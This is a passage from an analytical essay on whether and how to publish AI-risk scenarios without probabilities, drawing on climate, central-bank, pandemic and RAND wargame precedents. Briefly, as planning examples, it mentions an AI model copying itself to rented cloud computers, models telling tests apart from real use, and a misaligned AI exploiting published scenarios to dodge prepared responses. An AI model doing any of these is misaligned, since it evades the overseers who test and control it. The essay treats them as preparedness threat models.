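The alternative from Lempert and colleagues starts with a policy. Analysts look for the futures in which it would fail, then work out how likely those futures would have to be for a different policy to be the better choice. One such study produced a chart showing which strategy was best for different combinations of two probabilities, one for severe climate damage and one for high climate variability. Readers only had to decide which region of the chart they were in. Lempert and colleagues admitted that the method is still subjective, because analysts choose the models and the strategies. They also thought ordinary probabilities were more useful where science can set firm bounds on a problem, or where there are few ways to hedge.

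Demand for scenario probabilities persisted. In *Why we need climate scenario probabilities and how to get them*, researchers at EDHEC, a French business school, complain that scenarios without probabilities make it harder to value assets exposed to climate risk, since the buyer of a seaside hotel, for example, must settle on one price however many scenarios there are. The researchers estimated probabilities in two ways. One method assumes as little as possible beyond some basic constraints. The other starts with the carbon costs that economists recommend and adjusts them for how governments have behaved in the past. Both gave median warming of about 2.7°C in 2100. The agreement is encouraging, but the second method assumes that governments will continue to act as they have, which Grubler and Nakicenovic would not have accepted. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*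 (Ho, Budescu and Bosetti, 2019) used the subjective judgement of experts. By then, scientists were also disputing whether the highest-emissions scenario was realistic.

### Reporting what is possible

The philosopher Gregor Betz argues that when the evidence does not support a probability, scientists should not invent one, but they can still report what is possible given present knowledge. To do that properly, they have to separate outcomes they have shown to be consistent with present knowledge from those nobody has yet ruled out. An outcome belongs in the first group only if someone can give a positive argument for it, such as a past example or a well-founded model. Otherwise it stays in the second group until someone refutes it. A report that keeps the groups apart is more informative than a single list of "plausible" futures, without implying precision that the experts lack.

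The OECD paper would look different under this approach. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence is insufficient to discount any of their four scenarios, which puts all of them in the second group. They had a stronger case for Progress Stalls, because AI systems at that level already existed and people could have kept using them. For superintelligence, they could name possible causes, such as AI systems doing more of the research, but had no demonstration that those causes would be enough to produce it.

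New evidence can also rule out a scenario. The OECD paper's scenario of a plateau at the level of late 2025 was already out of date for software tasks when the paper came out. METR's 50 per cent time horizon had more than tripled between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper.

Betz's approach suits stress tests, which do not need probabilities. A list of possibilities helps much less when a department has found a weakness and must decide whether to pay for the repair, because far more things are possible than any budget can cover.

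### A decision with three futures

Suppose a government has to choose between waiting, preparing moderately and preparing heavily for advanced AI. The table gives an invented loss, in arbitrary units, for each choice in each of three futures. The number in brackets is the regret, which is the loss minus the smallest loss among the three choices in that future. For example, if progress continues, waiting gives a loss of 40 and the best choice, moderate preparation, gives a loss of 15, so the regret from waiting is 25.

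| Choice | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 40 (25) | 200 (150) |
| Moderate preparation | 10 (10) | 15 (0) | 120 (70) |
| Heavy preparation | 50 (50) | 45 (30) | 50 (0) |

A common rule for deciding without probabilities is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the government's scenarios cover only slow progress and continued progress, the largest regrets are 25 for waiting, 10 for moderate preparation and 50 for heavy preparation, so the rule selects moderate preparation. Adding take-off changes the largest regrets to 150, 70 and 50, and the rule then selects heavy preparation.

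A government that uses probabilities would compare expected losses instead. Let p be the chance of take-off, and split the remaining chance evenly between the other two futures. The expected losses are:

Moderate preparation: 12.5(1 − p) + 120p

Heavy preparation: 47.5(1 − p) + 50p

Heavy preparation has the lower expected loss when 70p > 35(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 1/3. Waiting is never the best choice with these numbers.

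Adding take-off to the set therefore moves a government that minimises regret to the plan it would choose if it thought take-off had more than a one-in-three chance. The publisher may not think the chance is that high. If the true chance is 5 per cent, heavy preparation has an expected loss of about 48 and moderate preparation about 18. If the publisher leaves take-off out, the government plans as if the chance were zero. If the true chance is 50 per cent, that mistake would raise its expected loss from about 49 to about 66. A publisher that gives no probabilities therefore still affects the decision through its choice of scenarios.

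Readers who assume that all listed futures are equally likely still face this problem. With three futures, they would give each a probability of one third, which is exactly the threshold at which the two plans have the same expected loss. With the UK set of five, they would give take-off 20 per cent and prepare moderately.

Another defect of minimising regret is that adding an option nobody would pick can change which option the rule selects. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth choice, scrapping existing safeguards, which saves 25 if progress is slow but costs 60 if it continues and 300 in a take-off. Its largest regret is 250, so the rule rejects it. But the best result under slow progress is now a gain of 25, which raises the regret from heavy preparation in that future from 50 to 75. The largest regret from moderate preparation is still 70, so the rule now selects moderate preparation.

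When the stakes are high enough, even a small chance of catastrophe can justify heavy preparation. If a take-off after moderate preparation caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 120, heavy preparation would have the lower expected loss at any probability above about 3.6 per cent. Someone who fears a catastrophe could therefore argue that the odds hardly matter, but that argument still relies on a probability, even if only a rough one. It also assumes that heavy preparation would limit the loss to 50, and a government might reasonably doubt that of any plan for dealing with AI systems that outperform its own experts.

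### Rankings and ranges

A publisher can give rough probabilities instead of exact odds or none. In its assessment definitions, the IPCC (2007) excluded likelihoods from scenarios but allowed "probabilistic futures", whose probabilities may be imprecise or qualitative.

In the example, ranking the three futures by likelihood would often be enough for the government to decide how much to prepare. If the three futures cover every possibility, moderate preparation has the lower expected loss whenever take-off is the least likely, and heavy preparation does whenever take-off is the most likely, however the remaining probability is split between slow and continued progress. The government would need numerical probabilities only if take-off ranked second.

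Ranges work in a similar way. If experts put the probability of take-off somewhere between 5 and 20 per cent, the government should prepare moderately, whichever end of the range is right. A range of 20 to 50 per cent includes the threshold at which the better plan changes, so it may be worth paying for more evidence before committing money. Disagreement about the other futures has little effect, because the threshold stays between 30 and 36 per cent whether all the remaining probability goes to slow progress or to continued progress. A publisher could report that threshold alongside the scenarios, which is close to what Lempert and colleagues proposed.

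A ranking of scenarios by likelihood needs numbers as well as words, because readers differ widely in what they take "unlikely" to mean. The ranking should also cover broad trajectories instead of detailed stories. The experts do not have to reach a consensus. The OECD could have asked each of its nine experts for a range and published all nine ranges, which would have shown how much they disagreed.

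If the scenarios were ranked by likelihood, departments might ignore the last one. The Office wants its scenarios to stretch officials' thinking, and a label such as "least likely" gives a busy official an excuse to skip one. But officials who get no ranking will make up their own, probably putting last whichever future seems strangest to them, and nobody else will be able to see or challenge it.

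### Joining scenarios to a probability distribution

Central banks face the same difficulty. In April 2025 the Bank of Canada replaced its usual single forecast with two scenarios and assigned no probabilities to them, because US trade policy was so uncertain that a single forecast would have seemed more precise than it was. Private forecasting firms often attach probabilities to their economic scenarios because their clients want one figure.

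Staff at the US Federal Reserve have long given policymakers scenarios, such as a credit crunch, without probabilities. They have also separately provided a distribution that shows the probability of weak growth but not its possible causes. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining the two with a method called Scenario Synthesis, first presented in *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025).

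The analyst first turns the main forecast and each scenario into a probability distribution for the same quantity, such as economic growth next year. A credit crunch scenario might centre on a fall of 0.4 per cent, with some spread on either side. The analyst also chooses a reference distribution, which should give the odds of every growth rate whatever its cause. It might come from a survey of forecasters or a statistical model. A computer then finds the weights that bring a mixture of the scenarios as close as possible to the reference. The mixture is

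f(y) = α₀p₀(y) + α₁p₁(y) + … + α_J p_J(y)

where y is growth, p₀ is the distribution under the main forecast, p₁ to p_J are the distributions under the scenarios, and the weights α add up to 1.

Adrian and colleagues measure closeness, in effect, by how often someone shown a single growth figure would guess wrongly whether it came from the mixture or the reference. The guesser would be wrong half the time if the two distributions were identical and never wrong if they did not overlap. An error rate well below one half, even with the best weights, means that the scenarios do not cover some outcomes that the reference includes.

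Adrian and colleagues tested the method on the Fed's scenarios from December 2007, the month economists later identified as the start of the US recession. The New York Fed's staff, who had a close view of the strain in credit markets, had produced a distribution with a 25 per cent chance that the economy would shrink. A survey of professional forecasters implied 7 per cent. The credit crunch scenario received a weight of 24 per cent with the New York distribution as the reference, but only about 1 per cent with the survey. Even the best mixture of scenarios fell well short of the New York distribution, because none of them was severe enough. Running this check at the time could have shown a central bank that it needed a more severe scenario.

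Adrian and colleagues warn that the weights are not in general probabilities, although they look like them. For example, a scenario in which the housing market fell further received a weight of about 1 per cent with both references, even though housing was at the centre of the crisis. The weight was small because the scenario's growth figure was so close to the main forecast that including it barely improved the match. The weights are probabilities only if one model produces all the scenarios and the reference, and if the scenarios' conditions do not overlap and together cover every possibility. In that case the mixture is the earlier formula for P(B), extended from two conditions to several.

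Even the method's inventors find it hard to keep weights distinct from probabilities. The special case did not apply in their second test, on the Fed's scenarios from December 2018, because several different models had produced the scenarios. Yet the summary they suggest for policymakers assigns "about 7%" to a recession that starts in the financial system, and most policymakers would surely take that as a probability. With a different reference, the weight was 0.3%. Matching growth and inflation together, instead of growth alone, raised the weight on a foreign slowdown from 17% to 38%.

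To use the method for AI, a publisher would need a quantity that every scenario forecasts and that someone will keep measuring. Official statistics provide this for growth. METR's time horizon is the obvious candidate for AI, but AI systems have already become too capable for one of its task suites to measure, and a suitable test would have to keep working even in a take-off. Each scenario would also need a distribution for that quantity. The OECD paper comes closest, with estimates of the length of task that AI could complete, but for most kinds of task in its Progress Accelerates scenario it gives only "more than a month". The UK scenarios would need more work because they are mainly prose and overlap by design.

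The reference probability would be the hardest input to supply. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 90 per cent chance of outperforming experts at nearly all cognitive work by 2030 if there is a take-off, and an average chance of 2.5 per cent in the other two futures, which are equally likely. If a panel of forecasters puts the overall chance at 20 per cent, the weight on take-off must also be 20 per cent, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.2. If the panel puts it at 40 per cent, the weight is about 43 per cent. The government in the earlier example would prepare moderately in the first case and heavily in the second. The weights depend almost entirely on the panel's figure, so whoever supplies the reference still has to solve the problem of assigning probabilities.

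Economists can compare decades of growth forecasts with what happened. AI forecasters have a much shorter record, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel underestimated how fast METR's time horizon would grow in 2026. A synthesis based on a panel that underestimates progress would give take-off too little weight, just as the 2007 survey gave too little to a credit crunch. Adrian and colleagues recommend running the synthesis with each credible reference and publishing the spread of weights. The spread for AI would probably be very wide, but officials could see which forecasters they would have to believe for heavy preparation to be the better plan.

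## The argument for publishing what the evidence cannot rule out

A publisher that cannot say how likely a scenario is may still have good reason to release it. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. Some important decisions about AI fall due before the evidence settles.
2. A scenario can improve those decisions even if nobody agrees on its probability.
3. The publisher has information or analysis that other people lack.
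4. Sharing the scenario confidentially would not work as well.
5. Careful publication does less harm than good.

The first two premises only support writing the scenario. A government could accept both and still keep the scenario private. The case for publishing also requires the other three premises, which depend on what the scenario contains, so the argument can succeed for one scenario and fail for another.

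### Decisions that fall due early

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and implement. If a law takes three years, a government that wants it in force at the start of 2030 has to begin by the start of 2027. Testing has also become less reliable because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

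AI companies already have to make decisions before the evidence is conclusive. In 2025, several of them tested new models, could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. Releasing them without those safeguards would also have been a decision, with no better evidence to support it.

The dilemma is not always a reason to act early. Some governments set requirements for AI models based on the computing power used to train them. Developers have since improved models by using more computing power when the models run, which may make those thresholds less effective. Waiting can also sometimes give a government better evidence. Yoshua Bengio told Transformer that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that empirical evidence for them was starting to appear (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). The first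 premise is therefore true of decisions that take years to carry out or are hard to reverse, but not of those that a government can postpone with little harm.

### Planning without a probability

Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented cloud computers. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show what officials can learn from a scenario without knowing how likely it is. They can ask who would detect the copy, which agency would take charge, and what legal power would let it order a shutdown. If no agency has that power, they have found a gap in legal authority.

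Official risk rankings can have gaps. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or that assessors expect to occur less than once in 100,000 years. Preparations for the top-ranked risk can also fail if it takes an unexpected form. Pandemic influenza led the UK's list from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as happened with COVID-19.

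Finding a gap does not show that it is worth closing. To set priorities, Mengesha and colleagues propose comparing a library of scenarios with 65 things a government might need to do, and looking for capabilities that help in many scenarios. In their pilot, most decision rules ranked mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. The exception was a rule that included only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright, which favoured containing AI systems already in use.

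The pilot is weak evidence because the researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice. Counting scenarios also gives each one equal weight, so the choice of scenarios affects the answer, as in the earlier example of minimising regret. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios in a US government planning exercise involved terrorism, which skewed its list of capabilities towards terrorist threats.

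### What the RAND games found

In its Infinite Potential games, RAND presents an AI crisis scenario to people who might have to respond to a real one and asks what they would do. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) covers 26 games run between April 2025 and May 2026. A game typically had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours. The players came from the United States, Europe and Asia. Some had worked in government, some led companies or civil-society groups, and others studied AI policy or worked at think tanks.

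In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining schemes or unemployment systems could respond. They also saw that income tax revenue could shrink just as demand for public spending rose, and worried that a few AI companies might become as powerful as governments. Competition between the United States and China left them with a dilemma, because adopting AI faster could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down could mean losing ground abroad. RAND recommends, among other things, authorising emergency spending in advance so that it can start once job losses pass a threshold.

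Another RAND report covers 26 games run between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios. The periods the two reports cover overlap and one scenario appears in both, so some games may be counted twice. RAND says on its page for the *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of these simulations.

Games with other scenarios produced more specific requests. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better biological surveillance and early warning among the proposed capabilities.

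These are sensible suggestions, but an official might have made most of them without playing. RAND reports what players said but doesn't compare their later decisions with those of similar people who did not play. The games also start from a future in which AI has outpaced government, so it is unsurprising that players found government unprepared. Rich Girven, one of the RAND researchers, compares the games to feedback in a control system, but players get their feedback from one another and the people running the game rather than from the real effects of their decisions.

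A better test would randomly assign officials to play a game or to spend the same amount of time reading a briefing. Independent judges who did not know which officials had played the game could then score each official's plan for a different crisis. Researchers could also follow the officials for a year to see whether any department changed a plan or a budget as a result.

One set of games casts some doubt on the second premise. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players' advice depended on how much time they thought the US government had to act, which depended on how they defined AGI. Players who thought the first country to build it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual processes. The scenario left the most important question open, and players answered it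 with beliefs they already held. A scenario without a probability seems more useful for finding gaps than for choosing between expensive responses.

### From writing to publishing

The third premise is easiest to defend in the case of AI developers. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal tests. They also have more capable systems in-house than the public can use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on policymakers to set up reporting that would reveal more of this evidence. But a developer could publish a dramatic scenario and withhold the test results that readers would need to judge it.

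Think tanks mostly have to offer analysis instead of private information, but analysis can still be valuable. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a new and realistic account of a catastrophe may be a public good. Once it exists, anyone can plan with it, and whoever paid for it captures only part of the benefit, so too few people pay for such work. This argument does not justify retelling a familiar story about runaway AI.

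The fourth premise is false for some scenarios. A game works just as well if nobody outside the room sees the script, and a ministry can close a gap in its own powers without telling the public how it found the gap. Publication is more useful when the people who need to prepare are numerous or unknown to the publisher, such as hospital managers, city officials and foreign governments. It also lets outsiders find mistakes, as a blogger did in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey question.

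Carpenter and colleagues think that some scenarios should stay private because malicious people could learn from them. A misaligned AI system, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, might also use them to avoid the actions that humans had prepared for and choose one they had not imagined. They accept that secrecy would make it harder to share and combine scenarios. Sometimes a publisher can omit only the dangerous part. Carpenter and colleagues' own story of a nerve-agent attack on the New York subway gives the timing and the number of passengers, but not how to make the agent.

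The fifth premise has the least evidence. Readers may mistake a scenario for a forecast, attackers may find it useful, and governments may adopt expensive policies against a remote danger. Nobody has weighed these harms against the benefits of publishing, which the RAND games do not measure. A publisher can only judge each scenario individually, which is much easier when the scenario contains no attack plan and recommends a cheap policy.

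### Countless futures

Even if all five premises hold, "the evidence cannot rule it out" is a very weak reason to choose one scenario over another. The evidence cannot rule out a future in which governments slow AI development, a hostile state overtakes them and a war follows, or one in which governments decline to slow down and then lose control of AI. These futures support opposite policies, and a writer could add thousands more. No publisher can release them all, so one that releases five must have had some other reason for choosing them, and readers need to know that reason.

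Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the best-known version of this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, although their target is probabilities. If they announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence. They argue that governments should also ask for the evidence behind estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI, especially before restricting what people may do, because a democratic government owes the public an explanation.

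Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify an estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. The first is to count similar past events, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, as scientists partly do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory covers AI progress and how governments will respond. That leaves the third, personal judgement. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

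A good track record would not settle who is right, they argue, because ordinary scoring barely detects exaggeration of rare events. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average difference between their logarithmic scores is tiny, roughly the square of that minimum, or 0.01². Random variation in an average of N scores shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. To see the difference, N must therefore be about

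1 / 0.01⁴ = 100,000,000

forecasts. With the Brier score, another common measure, the number is about a trillion.

Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling this exaggeration undetectable. The number is enormous because nearly all of the imagined forecasts concern ordinary events. Suppose someone tested the second forecaster on 300 separate, near-impossible events. If each really had a 1 per cent chance, there would be about a 95 per cent chance that at least one happened (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If none did, that would be good evidence of exaggeration. This reply does not answer their other point, because skill at judging other rare events may not carry over to AI.

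The objection still applies to a scenario published without a probability. Someone who says that extinction is possible has claimed less than someone who puts the probability at 1 per cent, and has given a government even less reason to act.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not ask forecasters to stop publishing. They want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, and they hold policymakers responsible for misusing forecasts. They do not object to forecasts of milestones such as benchmark scores or economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record. For policy on extinction, they recommend measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they prefer resilience, which means helping society withstand shocks and recover from them.

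Catastrophe scenarios would be less necessary if governments took only measures that were worthwhile anyway, but they would still be useful. Governments cannot afford every such measure, and a scenario can show where they are vulnerable. A commenter beneath the 2024 essay asked whether the uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can justify their claims that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The commenter suggested that policies should be helpful whether the risk is high or low.

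### A three-part test

Publishers can answer much of the objection by asking more of a scenario than that nobody can exclude it. They could publish only scenarios that have:

- a stated causal path from the present to the outcome, with the uncertain steps marked;
- early signs that someone could observe in time to respond;
- a decision that the scenario would change, and a person or body able to make it.

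The table applies the test to four scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the third as an example of the speculation that forecasters engage in.

| Scenario | Causal path | Early signs | Decision it would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model copies itself to rented cloud computers | It gets hold of its own files and a way to pay for servers | Attempts during testing; unexplained cloud accounts | Whether to give an agency the power to order a shutdown |
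| Automated research leads to rapid self-improvement | Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI | AI speeds up progress inside AI companies | Whether to make companies report that progress |
| AI cools the planet to help computers run faster, and humanity dies out | It gains enough power to alter the climate | None specific to this story | None beyond those for any loss of control |
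| Aliens land within ten years | None | None | None |

The first two scenarios pass. The third has a causal path of sorts, but it adds nothing to a set that already covers loss of control, because a government that had prepared for other ways of losing control of AI would do nothing differently.

The test rules out many scenarios but does not show how likely the remaining ones are. An inventive writer could still produce hundreds that pass, and a detailed causal path may make an unlikely scenario more convincing than it should be. When two passing scenarios support opposite choices on the same decision, as the two about slowing AI development might, publishing only one would mislead readers.

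To choose among the rest, a publisher could borrow the sampling method from Mengesha and colleagues. They picked three yes-or-no distinctions in advance, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They did this for each of four types of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Readers can see which distinctions the researchers used and propose others. But when several scenarios fitted one combination, the researchers chose the more severe ones, so the set is skewed towards severe outcomes.

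### Pricing catastrophes

Carpenter and colleagues propose a permanent institution for writing such scenarios and estimating their likelihood, a process they call "dark speculation". They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Analysts who rely on history see only the first group. Dark speculation is meant to help people imagine catastrophes in the third group before they happen.

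Their precedent comes from terrorism insurance. A US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time of day and the direction of the wind. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues would have an agency and a separate group of underwriters (people who assess and price risks for insurers) repeat the following steps:

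1. The agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. The underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the figures for real and imagined events into an estimate of the total risk.
5. The agency publishes the story and the estimates, then starts another story.

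The expected annual loss from one type of catastrophe is λ × ξ, where λ is how many times a year it happens on average and ξ is the average loss. If underwriters expect an event once in 1,000 years and a loss of £50 billion, the expected loss is £50 million a year. Let π be the share of this imagined risk that an analyst would notice without organised speculation. Compared with the underwriters' figure, that analyst's error is

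(π − 1) × λ × ξ

If π is 0.2, the analyst's estimate is £40 million a year too low.

The best feature of the proposal is that different people write the stories and judge their probability. Writers need to imagine the worst, and after weeks of work on a story they may come to believe in it. Underwriters who had no part in the writing can call it far-fetched and give it a very low probability. Carpenter and colleagues also want stories to include a pivotal event, where a different action would have prevented the catastrophe. Such a story identifies a decision, as the three-part test requires.

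Still, the proposal does not overcome Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. The formula measures the other analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, so it cannot show that speculation helps unless that estimate is sound. Carpenter and colleagues allow for underwriters misjudging losses, but in that part of the model they assume the errors average out to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that errors about AI extinction may mostly be in the same direction, because people who worry about it are more likely to study it. If the event in the example really happens once in 100,000 years, the true expected loss is £500,000 a year, and the agency has published a figure 100 times too high.

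Carpenter and colleagues also consider underwriters who share the writers' fears, and accept that these underwriters' estimates could lead a regulator to ban or delay AI without good reason. In their model, the outcome improves only if underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme. Unlike motor insurers, who can correct their prices when claims come in, underwriters of imaginary AI catastrophes would have no claims to learn from.

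The Atlanta exercise is an incomplete precedent, because insurers in it mainly estimated the loss if the bomb went off. That loss is much easier to estimate than the probability of an explosion, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection does not apply to estimates of it. An agency could therefore publish the loss and the pivotal event with some confidence, and give the probability as a wide range or leave it out.

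Dark speculation also sets no limit on the number of scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues propose that the agency continue as long as the next scenario is worth more than it costs, which could be forever. They say the best way to find out whether the full process is useful for AI is to run it, which nobody has tried.

### Public accountability

Another argument for publication is that people should be able to see and challenge any scenario an institution uses to justify imposing burdens or risks on them. This would be true even if officials had already made the best possible choice.

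Narayanan and Kapoor's own view of government supports publication. If a state must be able to explain its restrictions to the public, it cannot base them on a scenario the public has never seen. A ministry that limits access to powerful AI models because of an imagined attack should publish at least an outline of the attack, and one that leaves AI unregulated because it expects slow progress should publish that assumption.

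The argument also applies to companies that expose others to risk. Bengio and colleagues point out that many harms from AI would fall on people outside the company that built it, so the company may have too little incentive to prevent them. If its managers consider a severe outcome credible enough to plan for and continue anyway, outsiders have a claim to know. Several jurisdictions have begun to introduce measures such as safety disclosures, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Bengio and colleagues think these may increase accountability, although it is too early to be sure how useful they will be.

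The three-part test does not apply here. When a government spends public money on a scenario, the lack of a causal path gives the public more reason to see it. Accountability also requires different information from planning. Citizens need to know who approved the scenario, what it assumes, which alternatives officials rejected and what they did because of it. A vivid story set in 2030 may include none of this. Where details would help an attacker, officials could show the full version to a legislative committee and publish the rest.

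This argument covers far fewer scenarios than the first one. A think tank with no power over anyone does not owe the public its unused drafts. Publication also reaches only some of the people affected. The Singapore Consensus cites estimates that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI and 3.7 billion do not use the internet. A report on a government website does very little to make anyone accountable to these people.

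## Leaving out or withholding scenarios judged implausible

A publisher that decides against a scenario can do one of four things:

- never model it;
- drop it from a set, so that later readers see only the scenarios that remain;
- finish a report about it and then withhold the report;
- release the report late, or with parts removed.

Outsiders can spot a scenario dropped between editions by comparing the two, but the absence of one that was never modelled goes unnoticed until someone thinks to ask about it. People also leave scenarios out for reasons that have little to do with plausibility, so it helps to know who judged a scenario implausible and what test they used.

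### Mild scenarios that nobody ran

In December 2021, ministers had to decide whether England needed more restrictions to slow Omicron, a new COVID-19 variant. Modellers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine ran scenarios that varied how well Omicron escaped immunity and how well booster vaccines worked. With no further restrictions, they projected about 25,000 deaths by the end of April in the most optimistic scenario, with hospital admissions peaking at more than 2,000 a day, and about 75,000 deaths in the most pessimistic. In every scenario, they assumed that Omicron was as severe as Delta, the previous variant, although doctors in South Africa were already reporting milder illness.

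Fraser Nelson, then editor of *The Spectator*, asked on Twitter why the set did not include a milder Omicron. Graham Medley, who chaired the committee of modellers advising the government, replied that such a scenario would not inform anything, because decision-makers are mostly interested in situations that require a decision. He added that modellers generally model what policy teams ask for.

Medley's test was whether a scenario would require action, not whether a mild Omicron was plausible. That was the wrong test here, because ministers were already deciding whether to impose costly restrictions, which would have achieved the least in the mild scenario.

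Leaving out a scenario can change which option looks best, as in the earlier example of a government preparing for AI. Someone who treats slow progress, continued progress and take-off as equally likely expects the same loss, about 48, from moderate and heavy preparation. Without slow progress, the expected losses become 67.5 for moderate preparation and 47.5 for heavy, so heavy preparation looks clearly better even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

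The omission seems to have done little harm in England. Modellers at Warwick later ran milder versions, ministers imposed no further restrictions, and admissions peaked at a little over 2,000 a day. That peak was close to the optimistic scenario, so the episode shows only that the original range stopped too soon at the mild end, not that it was badly wrong.

The UK government's first AI scenarios had a similar gap. In *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the Government Office for Science explains that it deliberately left out any largely benign or favourable scenario because it wanted futures without new government policy, and most of the experts it consulted thought AI would need some policy to go well. It also states that a better future was not implausible.

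"AI Disappoints", the mildest of the five, scored 1 out of 5 for capability. Every scenario that scored 4 or 5 included a serious problem, such as widespread misuse or a public backlash over lost jobs. A department could therefore test a plan against weak AI or against capable AI that caused trouble, but not against capable AI that mostly went well. That would make it hard to tell whether an expensive safeguard was worth having in every future or only in the bad ones. The "Augmented Growth" scenario in the 2026 set partly filled this gap.

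### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Climate scientists have recently dropped RCP8.5, their most famous scenario. It was the highest of four "representative concentration pathways" introduced in the early 2010s. The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that human emissions would trap by 2100. According to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, the scenario assumed no climate policy, a dramatic expansion of coal and high population growth. In 2013 the IPCC's best estimate was that under RCP8.5 the world would be 4.3°C warmer by 2081–2100 than before industrialisation, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4°C.

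These assumptions were less strange at the time. Over the previous decade, global carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 30 per cent and coal use by nearly 50 per cent, while cleaner energy remained expensive in most countries. The scientists who built RCP8.5 meant it to fall at roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios that other researchers had published.

That does not mean there is a 10 per cent chance of even higher emissions. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* explains that nobody had designed the underlying scenarios to be equally likely, so counting them could not give a probability. Counting the UK's five AI scenarios could not give one either.

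Many research papers went further and called RCP8.5 "business as usual", as if it were what would happen without climate action. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that more realistic baselines would make for better policy. An inflated baseline makes a policy look more effective than it is, because some of the emissions it appears to prevent would never have happened. Two scientists had already criticized RCP8.5's coal assumptions in 2017, calculating that the scenario needed a five-fold increase in coal use by the end of the century, which they considered exceptionally unlikely.

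In *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the RCP8.5 scenario. They found that its total emissions were within 1 per cent of the historical total. They also argued that it best matched the emissions expected up to mid-century under current and stated policies, and that its emissions in 2100 were still highly plausible. They concluded that it would remain useful for measuring physical risk, especially over the next few decades.

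The historical match is weak evidence for the later part of the scenario. All four pathways started from the same emissions and had diverged for only about 15 years, so a close fit to one did little to rule out the others. Critics applied the same method to the newer generation of scenarios and found that two with much lower emissions fitted the near term better than RCP8.5's successor did. Defenders also argued that climate models leave out some of the carbon that warming releases from soils and forests. That is a reason to study high levels of warming, but it does not make a five-fold rise in coal use more likely.

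Much of the dispute is now settled, because over the past decade emissions have followed RCP4.5, one of the two middle pathways, more closely than RCP8.5. Hausfather told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was "a reasonable criticism" that people had too often interpreted RCP8.5 as business as usual. Detlef van Vuuren, who has long helped develop emissions scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 had always been a low-probability, high-risk scenario.

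### The new high case

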